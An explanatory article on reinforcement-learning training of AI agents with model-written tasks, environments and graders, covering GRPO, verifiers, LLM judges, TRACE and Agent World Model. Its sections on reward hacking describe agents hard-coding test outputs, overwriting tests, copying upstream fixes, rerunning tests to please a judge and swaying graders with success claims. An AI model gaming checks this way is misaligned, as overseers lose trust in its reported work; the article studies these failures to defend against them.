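# Training AI agents on tasks written and graded by other AI systems

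## How AI agents are trained on graded tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try something, scoring the result, and changing the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to turn large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, into agents that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. This training needs a great many tasks and a way to score every attempt. People are slow and expensive at producing both, so developers now have AI models write tasks, build the software in which agents practise, and grade the results.

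For example, an agent might have to fix a Python library that crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. A set of tests determines whether the agent has succeeded.

### The training loop

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that sell training tasks, for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They use "environment" to mean the set of actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task is an instruction in that environment plus a grader that scores attempts. For the leap-day bug, the environment is a machine with a terminal, an editor and a copy of the library's code repository, frozen at the faulty version. The task consists of the bug report and the tests.

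The policy is the model being trained. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from the history so far (every action and everything the environment returned) to a probability for each possible next action. The agent never sees the full state of the environment, only the output of the commands it has run. It lists the files, opens the date module, reproduces the crash, edits a line, runs its own check, edits again and submits. One complete attempt like this is a rollout.

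*Li²SAO* (2026) describes how one coding pipeline scores an agent's work. A script starts a fresh container, which is an isolated copy of the machine, and resets the repository to the faulty version. It then applies the agent's changes (the patch), restores the protected test files, and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to do so, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The reward is 1 if all tests of both kinds pass and 0 otherwise. If the container never started or the connection to the model dropped, the pipeline excludes the rollout from training instead of counting it as a failure.

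The training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, and the cycle starts again with new tasks. *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle the generation-execution-feedback loop. Supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, trains a model to imitate recorded attempts and needs only one good recording of a task. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task with different outcomes.

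### Eight attempts at one bug

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone: the task may have been trivial. The training algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on that task. An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network to supply it, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of attempts at the same task and takes their average score as the baseline. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

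advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator in the advantage formula to avoid dividing by zero.

Say the agent makes eight attempts at the leap-day bug and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Other outcomes give these values:

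| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the weights. When all eight repairs fail or all eight work, the algorithm has no difference in outcome to learn from.

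Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) had a model with 7 billion parameters attempt 100 household chores in a text simulation, eight times each. All eight attempts failed on 25 chores and succeeded on 14, leaving only 61 groups with mixed results. Generating rollouts took about 95% of the running time in their training runs, so the uniform groups wasted a lot of time. They also weaken the signal from the mixed groups, because the update averages over all rollouts in a batch, including those that contribute zero.

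If the policy solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1−p)^G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). With eight attempts, this chance is 85% for a task with a 2% pass rate and under 1% for one with a 50% pass rate. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% across the 215,608 problems of a large mathematics dataset.

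Several people who build environments told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts has about a 73% chance of containing a success. One interviewee described a mix of tasks, some with pass rates of 0%, some 5% and some 30%, because tasks that are out of reach at the start may become learnable later. A pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible, and one founder wanted to rule that out by having a second person solve it blind.

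In the same mix, developers drop a task once the policy passes it about 70% of the time, probably because compute does more good on tasks with more left to learn. Groups of attempts that all get the same result cannot be the reason, since at a 70% pass rate about 94% of groups of eight still include both passes and failures.

One remedy for groups in which every patch fails is partial credit, which rewards each patch for the share of tests it passes. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a 30-billion-parameter model, and training collapsed. Most tests in a repository are pass-to-pass, meaning that they pass before the bug is fixed and should still pass afterward. If 95 of 100 tests already pass, an agent that does nothing scores 0.95, while one that fixes the bug but breaks ten other tests scores 0.90. The all-or-nothing reward wastes the groups in which every patch fails,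 but it raised the same model's score from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Partial credit can work if the tests are weighted carefully. A scheme that gives more weight to tests that fewer of the current patches pass reached 38.3%.

GRPO has two further weaknesses that matter for graders. First, it gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, it cannot distinguish the step where the agent found the faulty line from a later edit that ruined the repair. Second, it gives rare successes the most weight, including a lone pass that came about by luck. By the formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, which gives the +2.65 in the table.

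### What the different graders measure

An executable verifier is a program that checks the result of a rollout, as the tests do here. It measures what the code does when it runs, which is what users of the library care about, and claims in the agent's log can't change the result. But it misses anything its author didn't include. If no test covers 29 February in a year that is not a leap year, a patch that accepts that date passes. Tests also don't measure whether a fix is clean or clumsy, which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about. Despite these limits, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using the results of running the code as the main reward for bug fixing wherever a repository has tests, with other signals as supplements.

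Other graders assess the patch without running it. One is an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score a rollout. If the judge receives only the bug report and the patch, it has to determine whether the repair is correct, which may be as hard as making the repair. If it also receives a reference answer, such as the fix that the library's maintainers adopted, it only has to compare the patch with that answer. However, the judge may then mark down a correct repair that takes a different approach, and someone first has to produce a reference for each newly invented task.

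A reward model is trained to predict which outputs people or other models would prefer or, in bug fixing, which patches would pass the tests. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one that predicts whether a patch would pass. It takes in the whole rollout and answers yes or no, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Unlike a pass/fail test, this score can rank two failed patches. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a similar grader to pick the best of 26 attempts. Its success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when they showed it only the patch and hid the agent's working. The patch alone determines whether the bug is gone, so the grader was relying on the agent's account of its own work. In one wrong attempt that it accepted, it gave most attention to passages where the agent said it had succeeded.

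Shum and colleagues also found that a reward model's ability to pick the best finished attempt is a poor predictor of its usefulness in training. Two reward models improved results by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to choose among finished attempts. When used as the reward in training, one gave steady progress and the other made training collapse. The one that failed was worse at separating right from wrong attempts across the whole range, and its scores matched the true chance of success far less closely. Selection only requires the top of the ranking to be right, whereas GRPO and similar methods use every score in the group. With a good reward model added to the tests, the agent reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% with tests only. With the reward model alone, the agent improved faster at first but ended up weaker.

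A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge applies to a rollout. For the leap-day repair, the criteria might be that the patch handles century years, leaves the function's interface unchanged and adds a test. Huang and colleagues place rubrics between pass/fail grading and a general ranking by preference. Anyone can read and dispute the criteria, but a model still decides whether each one is met, and a rollout gets no credit for qualities that aren't listed. Rubrics matter most for tasks that no program can grade, such as giving medical advice or writing creative prose.

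### Wrong scores and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects.

In a group of eight attempts, if a badly written test fails the only sound repair, all eight attempts fail and the one useful example is lost. If a sound repair fails while other attempts pass, it gets a negative advantage and training pushes the policy away from it. A false positive does the most harm on a hard task. When seven attempts fail and one wrong patch passes, that patch receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest a group of eight can produce.

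Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. An agent might write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it might overwrite the test files, which is a good reason to restore them before scoring. Reward hacking often starts as an accidental false positive that training reinforces into a habit. It can also occur without a false positive. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that look up later versions of the repository, which contain the real fix. The tests are right to accept the copied patch, but the agent has practised copying instead of repair. Interviewees consistently named robustness against such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

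### Five jobs for an AI system

At the $200 to $2,000 that these interviewees mostly quoted for one task, the appeal of automation is plain. An AI system can take over five jobs:

1. Splitting tasks. A model cuts a large job into sub-tasks with graders of their own, such as reproducing the crash, finding the faulty function and repairing it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may cope with the pieces where it could not judge the whole.
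2. Writing tasks. Jain and colleagues had a model compose bug reports from code changes and failing tests. Agents trained on 400 recorded attempts at such tasks solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 28.0% for agents trained on the same number from real reports.
3. Building environments. A model can write the software as ordinary code, or a neural network can play the part of the software and predict what each action would return. Neither is safe from shoddy work: a lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-coded website copies are too buggy to be of use.
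4. Writing verifiers. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests. A test earns a reward only if it fails on the faulty code and succeeds on the corrected code, and it earns more the better it separates correct patches from incorrect ones.
5. Judging results. A model scores the rollout itself, as an LLM judge or a reward model.

In the last two jobs, the score depends on an AI system, but the two fail in different ways. A verifier is a fixed text, whoever wrote it, so a developer can read it, run it on the faulty and the corrected code before training begins, and discard it if it gives the wrong result on either. Jain and colleagues found that a large share of model-written tests either passed on the faulty code or failed on the correct repair, often because the test itself had a bug. Any gap in the verifier that this check misses stays in the same place until somebody fixes it.

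A learned grader has no text that people can inspect, and its errors depend on the attempts it is shown. Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples picked worse attempts when given more candidates, because a larger pool was more likely to include a strange attempt that scored higher than it deserved. Training a policy against such a grader also searches for high-scoring attempts, but for much longer, and the policy's output changes along the way. *DeepSeekMath* accounted for this in 2024 with a variant of its method that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

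## Iterated amplification and TRACE: splitting hard tasks into sub-tasks

Some jobs, such as designing a city's transit system or defending a big computer network, are too large for any one person to do or grade. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposed training models for such jobs by breaking the jobs into pieces small enough for people to handle. The method assumes that a person can break any piece of the job into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces unaided.

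### How iterated amplification works

The training loop has four steps:

1. People demonstrate very small sub-tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. A model learns to imitate them.
2. People take a slightly larger task and split it into pieces the model can now do. "Defend these servers and routers" becomes a question about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how the two kinds of attack might interact.
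3. The model answers each piece, and a person combines the answers into an answer to the larger task.
4. The model trains on the larger task paired with the combined answer, until it can produce such an answer in one go. The loop then restarts with a larger task.

A person working with several copies of the model should do somewhat better than one copy alone. Training the model to match the team's answers then makes the team better too. Nobody needs to know the right answer to the large task in advance, because the way people combine the answers to the sub-tasks defines what counts as a good answer.

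*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. A question about twelve shuffles can be split into where the item is after six and where an item in that position goes after six more. Other problems included finding the shortest route through a network and evaluating a variable that depends on a chain of earlier ones.

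These experiments used a short hand-written program instead of people to split questions and combine the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could call the program less often. They called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The amplified model learned nearly as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The experiments fairly tested whether the training loop stays stable when a model learns from answers it helped to produce. But each problem came with a known, exact way to split it, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split messy real-world tasks.

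### Splitting the grading

Another approach is to divide up the grading rather than the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called this recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People train a first agent with a reward model built from their feedback. That agent helps them grade a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them grade a third, and so on.

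Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training attempt would be too slow, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user then uses these reports to score the novel. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train each helper on feedback about that job alone.

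Leike and colleagues state that the scheme assumes grading a task is easier than doing it. The scheme also requires a complete list of helper jobs. If no helper checks whether the plot is stolen from another book, the novel-writing agent may learn to steal plots, since nothing in its score discourages it. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the grading while another looks for what the first left out. They offered the scheme as a research direction, with no guarantee that it would succeed.

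### The arithmetic of ten steps

Both proposals aimed to provide supervision that people could not otherwise give. Developers of AI agents now split tasks because agents rarely complete long ones, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.028)^8, or about 20%, so in about four groups out of five every attempt fails and the agent learns nothing. If the agent instead practises one of the steps as a separate task, 94% of groups contain both successes and failures.

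The comparison looks different as the agent improves:

| Pass rate on each step | Pass rate on all ten steps | Mixed groups of eight, one step | Mixed groups of eight, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% | 20% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 57% | 97% |

A single step also takes less time than the whole task. If all ten steps are equally long, eight attempts at the whole task take as long as eight attempts at each step. If the agent gets each step right 70% of the time, the attempts at the whole task produce 0.2 mixed groups on average, while the attempts at separate steps produce 9.4. Training on separate steps also makes penalties more precise. In a failed attempt at the whole task, about seven of the ten steps are right on average (if the agent carries on after a mistake), but GRPO penalises all ten equally.

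Once each step succeeds 90% of the time, though, the whole task yields more mixed groups than a single step does. Splitting is therefore most useful early on, to get the agent to the point where it can sometimes complete the whole task. It also takes extra work that the table doesn't show. Every sub-task needs its own grader, and to practise step seven separately, the agent needs an environment where the first six steps are already done.

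### TRACE: a practice environment for each missing skill

In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of sub-tasks. Their system, built at Stanford University, looks for skills that an agent lacks and has a language model write a practice environment for each. They tested it mainly on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues.

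First, the agent attempts many tasks, and an analysis model compares the successes with the failures. It draws up a fixed list of candidate skills, which the paper calls capabilities, such as looking up the right record or checking the rules before cancelling a booking. It then goes through every attempt and marks each skill as present, lacking or not needed. For each skill, TRACE computes

gap = share of failed attempts that lack the skill − share of successful attempts that lack it

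counting only attempts where the skill was needed. TRACE keeps a skill if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and if at least 10% of all failures lack it. The subtraction screens out supposed weaknesses that are just as common when the agent succeeds. It also catches bad labels, because Kang and colleagues define a capability as something a task can't be solved without. A successful attempt marked as lacking the skill must therefore involve a mistake in the label or in the description of the skill.

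On τ²-Bench this produced four skills. In ten repeated analyses, three of them came up every time and the fourth came up eight times. The failures behind them are quite specific:

- Structured data reasoning: the agent reads the wrong fare from a nested list of cabin prices, and the payment fails.
- Tool-calling precision: it refunds a gift card when the customer paid by credit card.
- Multi-step completion: a customer wants two reservations cancelled and a third changed. The agent cancels one and says goodbye.
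- Precondition verification: it cancels a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel.

Next, a second model writes an environment for each skill as a program. The program uses a random number to generate fictional customers, flights or orders, along with a request and its correct solution, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. The tools look the same as in the real benchmark. In the data-reasoning environment, the grader checks that the final database matches the one the correct action would have produced and that the agent told the customer the required facts. An attempt scores 1.0 if it meets both conditions, 0.3 if it changes the database correctly but reports the wrong facts, and 0 if it makes the wrong change, even if the agent claims success.

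This is an executable verifier, although a model wrote it. For requests that only ask for information, the program checks only whether the required values appear in the agent's messages, so an agent that listed every price in the database would pass.

In line with the arithmetic above, the instructions to the model that writes environments specify tasks that the untrained agent solves about 30–60% of the time, partial scores where possible, and a trial run in which scores differ within more than 60% of groups.

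Training then adds an adapter for each skill, a comparatively small set of extra weights that GRPO adjusts while the original model stays frozen. Each adapter has about 5% as many weights as the model. Finally, a small router learns to choose one adapter for each word or word fragment that the agent produces. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the pass rates were as follows:

| Method | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
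|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| GRPO on the target tasks | 37.8% | not reported |
| Best outside method | 39.6% | 32.6% |
| Practice on one skill | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| TRACE, all skills | 48.2% | 41.0% |

The best competing method on τ²-Bench was GEPA, which left the model's weights unchanged and refined written descriptions of the same skills in its prompt. Describing the missing skills evidently helped, but training the model on them helped more. A stronger model with 27 billion parameters gained less from training, rising from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-Bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

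For τ²-Bench, the analysis model analyzed failed attempts at the benchmark itself, so the practice targeted the weaknesses that the test measures. For SWE-bench Verified, Kang and colleagues looked for missing skills in a separate set of tasks. The gains from training for τ²-Bench carried over only partly to ToolSandBox, another test of tool use. The agent's average score there rose from 0.411 to 0.482, about half the gain from training for ToolSandBox directly, and the number of perfect solutions went from 19 to 20 out of 129.

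Nearly half of TRACE's total gain on τ²-Bench came from keeping a separate adapter for each skill and learning when to use each one. A single adapter trained on a mixture of all the practice environments reached only 40.9%, barely more than practice on one skill.

### ARISE: following weaknesses as they change

TRACE identifies its list of skills before training starts. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) revises its list as the agent learns, and it doesn't split tasks into sub-tasks. Periodically, a model reads recent rollouts and writes criteria, each paired with a piece of advice. A judge model marks whether each attempt meets each criterion. If the agent rarely meets a criterion, the system adds the matching advice to the agent's prompt. Once the agent almost always meets it, the system drops the pair. In one training run, the system introduced 36 criteria and retired 21.

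ARISE computes a GRPO-style advantage for the task outcome and another for the verdicts on each criterion, then takes a weighted average. Eight attempts that all fail can differ in whether the agent checked its work, so they can still provide a training signal.

ARISE also uses the verdicts to guide its choice of tasks. It estimates the probability p that the agent shows a given ability on a given type of task, and weights that pairing by p(1 − p)². The weight is highest at p = 1/3, so ARISE favours abilities that the agent shows sometimes but not yet usually.

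A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way went from 23.4% to 45.6% on SkillsBench, a test of specialised professional work, and from 41.6% to 50.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It received none of the written advice during these tests. VADE, a method that selects tasks by success or failure alone, reached 38.7% on SkillsBench, so much of the gain there probably came from the 1,728 training tasks rather than from the criteria. But ARISE reached in 50 steps the score that training on outcomes alone reached in 150. Fixing the criteria in advance gave worse results, even when the list contained every criterion ARISE had used at any point.

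### Rewards for milestones inside one task

Another approach keeps the long task whole and rewards the agent for partial progress. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) does this for agents that operate websites. The team had found that agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of their attempts. Their training method, MiRA, adds rewards for reaching milestones, as judged by a larger model. It raised a 12-billion-parameter model's score from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. The previous best open model had scored 38.4%, so the milestones account for much less than the full 36.6-point gain.

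Some environments make a judge unnecessary. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes a method that detects milestones from changes in the environment, for instance when an agent in a simulated kitchen picks up an object or finishes heating it. *MileGPO* (2026) presents a way to infer milestones from successful rollouts. If the successful agents all happened to list the files first, this could be mistaken for progress, so the method includes a step meant to separate real progress from incidental correlation.

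An agent may learn to collect milestones without finishing the task, wherever the milestones come from. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) recounts the standard example, a boat-racing game that gave points for picking up items as well as for winning. The agent circled in a small area, collected the same items over and over, and never completed the race.

Language-model agents have equivalents. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses an LLM judge to check, among other things, whether an agent has repeatedly made fixes and retested. An agent can satisfy that judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

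Researchers have tried several defences:

- Pay for intermediate steps only if the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) applies this to a grader that looks up evidence before judging long answers. Without the condition it searched too much, and with a reward for the final judgement alone it searched too little.
- Use penalties only. *Lean4AgenticRL* subtracts a point for steps such as pointless repetition and never adds one, so there is nothing to collect. *HIPIF* (2026) similarly penalises only steps that the environment's response clearly shows to be mistakes.
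- Stop adding the rewards up. When an agent's value is the sum of its step rewards, more steps mean more reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that taking the lowest future reward instead greatly reduces the problem, presumably because extra easy steps can't make up for a bad one.

These are practical fixes, and the *OpenReward* paper makes no claim to have eliminated reward hacking. There is, however, one kind of milestone reward with a proof behind it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state of the environment, for example the share of the task completed so far. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

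shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the leap-day bug example, suppose γ is 1 and Φ rises by 0.3 when the date module works. With a flat bonus of 0.3 for each repair, an agent could break and repair the module repeatedly to collect 0.3 each time. With the potential, breaking the module subtracts 0.3 from the reward, so the cycle adds nothing. The boat's bonuses likewise cancel out when it returns to an earlier state.

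The theorem guarantees that any policy optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced well-known failures of earlier milestone rewards to bonuses that didn't have this form.

The guarantee applies to the best possible policy but doesn't cover how quickly training finds it. Under GRPO, the bonuses can also cancel out. With γ at 1, the bonuses in a rollout add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the designer sets the potential to zero when a rollout ends, so that an agent can't keep the bonus for unfinished work, all eight attempts at a task receive the same total bonus. GRPO then removes it by subtracting the group's average. Exact shaping can therefore only help an algorithm that gives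 separate credit to each step.

In practice, developers mostly give up the guarantee. Wang and colleagues write that exact potentials are rarely workable for complicated environments, and that their own method uses progress signals that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They also describe their milestones as extra rewards that don't bias the agent against its main goal, but without the theorem they have to show this by experiment.

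### Do good parts make a good whole?

All these methods assume that an agent trained or graded on the parts will do well on the whole. The simplest way this can fail is that errors accumulate. If 95% of the parts that pass their grader are correct, and errors are independent, then ten passing parts will all be correct only about 60% of the time.

Iterated amplification is inherently prone to compounding errors, because the model's answers at one level become training data for the next. In the shuffling problem, a model that is right 99% of the time about six shuffles produces answers for twelve that are right about 98% of the time. If the model copied every mistake, five such doublings would reduce its accuracy to 72%. Christiano and colleagues observed only a slight loss at each level. Their splitting program returned a question mark when the sub-answers contradicted each other, which probably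 kept some errors out of the training data, but few real tasks allow such a clear consistency check. Leike and colleagues left open whether small grading mistakes grow from one agent to the next or whether training can be set up to dampen them.

Some tasks are also hard to split because the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. In the network example, working out how attacks on servers and routers interact may be as hard as the original problem. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole, but they reply that the split only has to help a little and that the trained model can solve the task in a completely different way. This is a good answer to the efficiency concern, but it doesn't help when nobody can find a split that improves the result at all.

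TRACE gives the best evidence here that practice on parts carries over to complete tasks, because Kang and colleagues measured success on those. However, one of the four missing skills was continuing after the first part of a request. An agent could perform every individual cancellation perfectly and still lack this skill, so the system had to make finishing the whole request something to practise too.

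A task that involves human values can go wrong as a whole even if every part is fine. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that books a restaurant for a group. The agent has three harmless sub-tasks: ask each person for their preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. Done in that order, they produce one reservation. But the agent could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and look for the overlap afterwards. Each sub-task would still be done properly, and a checker that tested only whether the group had a suitable table would approve.

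The example comes from a proposal to train a model to split tasks, which people did in iterated amplification. A planner model divides a hard task into sub-tasks. A weaker model, trained on human feedback and roughly as capable as a person, solves and judges each one. The planner assembles the solutions, and a rule-based verifier checks whether the final result is correct. If people's values change, developers can update the weaker model and continue. Mai and colleagues hypothesise that a planner rewarded for acceptable parts will also learn to assemble them acceptably, which they call part-to-complete generalisation. They report no experiments.

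Their outline gives the planner the verifier's reward plus the sum of the judge's scores for the sub-tasks. Taken literally, this repeats the boat-race mistake. If each sub-task can earn up to one point, a planner that cuts a job into twenty trivial pieces can get four times as many points from the judge as one that cuts it into five sensible ones. Averaging the scores would remove that incentive. Over-splitting would be especially harmful here because, as Mai and colleagues point out, simpler pieces leave more of the logic to the assembly, which the judge doesn't check. They recommend pieces about as complex as a person can check. They also suggest limiting how the planner may combine pieces (a ban on nested loops would have prevented the surplus bookings) and having the weaker model judge a summary of the complete solution.

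The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists reward hacking and generalisation from parts to wholes as central questions. Mai and colleagues say their framework doesn't address whether the planner's internal goals match the ones it was trained on. To test how far the hypothesis holds, they propose training on risky specialist tasks with a non-expert who gives feedback only on the parts, then evaluating the complete solutions.

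## Agent World Model and DeepSeek-V3.2: environments, tasks and checks written by models

TRACE builds practice environments that target one agent's weaknesses on one benchmark. Other developers use models to build environments in bulk for general training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one such pipeline, Agent World Model, in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to generate 1,000 imitation apps and websites and 10,000 tasks, each with its own checking program. Apart from the prompts, people supplied little more than a list of 100 popular websites.

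### From a website's name to a working environment

OpenAI's GPT-5 writes every part, in roughly the order a software company would. It starts with scenarios, which are short descriptions of apps or websites. One filter keeps those whose users mostly create, look up, change and delete records, and another removes near-duplicates. The first filter removes news sites, encyclopedias and search engines because a model can't convincingly fake their content. A music service can stay, since playlists are easy to fake even if songs are not. The final thousand scenarios include imitations of real services, such as Gmail and Jira, and invented ones, such as a booking site for pet sitters.

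These environments recreate what a website does, but without pages or buttons. The agent works entirely through tools, which are functions it calls by name.

The model then writes ten tasks for each scenario. Each task must include every detail the agent needs, require no clicking, and assume the user is already logged in. One task for a music service is to create a playlist called "Morning Focus 2025", describe it as "Upbeat but not distracting", and add Daft Punk's ten most popular tracks.

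The tasks come before the software and determine what the model builds:

1. Database. The model designs tables for everything the ten tasks mention. The playlist task needs artists, playlists, and tracks with a popularity score.
2. Sample data. It fills the tables with records that make every task possible. The prompt asks for records that match a search and others that don't, so the agent has to find the right ones.
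3. Tools. It lists the tools with their inputs and outputs, then writes the code. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. In early trials, writing that much code without a list first often produced tools that didn't fit together.
4. Verification code. For each task, it writes a Python function that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. It also describes in words what success and failure would look like.

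The pipeline runs the database, the sample data and the tools as soon as the model has written them. If something crashes, a model summarises the error message and the writing model tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of these components worked on the first attempt. The pipeline accepts a few faulty tables or records, but the finished environment should start and list its tools.

This procedure catches crashes but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. A tool that cancels the wrong order would pass, because no step of the pipeline attempts the tasks. GPT-5.1 later found at least one bug in 74 of 100 sampled environments. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs were traced to unhandled inputs such as missing values. This is unsurprising because the prompt used to generate the code forbids error handling and any validation beyond data types.

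### The playlist task, from first call to final score

An agent attempting the playlist task must first ask for the list of tools. It might then look up Daft Punk, sort the tracks by popularity, create the playlist, add ten tracks and report to the user. Creating the playlist adds a row to a table containing the playlist's name, description and owner.

If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the rollout ends immediately with a reward of −1. This rule cut the average rollout length by about 27%. Without it, the format error rate stayed above 20% even after 50 training steps.

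When the agent finishes, the verification function opens both copies of the database. For this task, it would look for a playlist that exists only in the later copy and compare its name, description and tracks with the request. The function returns these findings but doesn't decide whether the agent succeeded. GPT-5, now acting as an LLM judge, reads the findings and the log of the attempt, then chooses one of four labels: completed (reward 1.0), partially completed (0.1), agent error (0) or environment error (0).

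Wang and colleagues give two cases that show why they use both code and a judge. In one, an agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. The log showed that the request had succeeded, but a program that expected a change would have marked the attempt as a failure. In the other, a tool error misled an agent into creating a duplicate of an event and adding a session to the duplicate. The later calls all succeeded, so the log looked fine, but the database showed that the original event hadn't changed.

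Unlike an executable verifier, a judge that also reads the agent's log might be persuaded by what the agent writes there. The judge's prompt includes a warning that the verification results may be wrong and shouldn't be relied on fully, so the judge can overrule a correct check as well as a faulty one.

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade 100 attempts five times each. Two verdicts on the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time, and about 9% of attempts received at least one dissenting verdict. These figures measure the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy, because making the same mistake all five times would count as full agreement.

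The 0.1 reward for partial completion can count as much as the reward for full completion, because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of 16 earns 0.1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is +3.87, the same as if it had fully completed the task and the others had earned 0. Partial completion counts for little only if another attempt in the group completes the task.

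An attempt that fails because of a bug in the environment also scores 0, so it can discourage correct actions, as a false negative does. The coding pipeline in *Li²SAO* excludes attempts that fail for technical reasons. In Agent World Model, about 4% of attempts ran into environment errors.

### What the agents learned

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. To save computing power, they used only 526 of the environments and 3,315 tasks. Each training step covered 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and every attempt had its own copy of the environment. An attempt could last up to 20 turns, and training ran for at most 96 steps.

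Agent World Model tested its agents on three outside benchmarks. τ²-Bench covers customer service, BFCLv3 measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs, and MCP-Universe uses real tools for jobs such as financial analysis and finding locations. For comparison, it also trained agents on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the software.

| Model size | Training environment | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
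|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | none | 54.9% | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| | simulated by GPT-5 | 55.5% | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| | Agent World Model | 64.5% | 22.6% | 6.7% |
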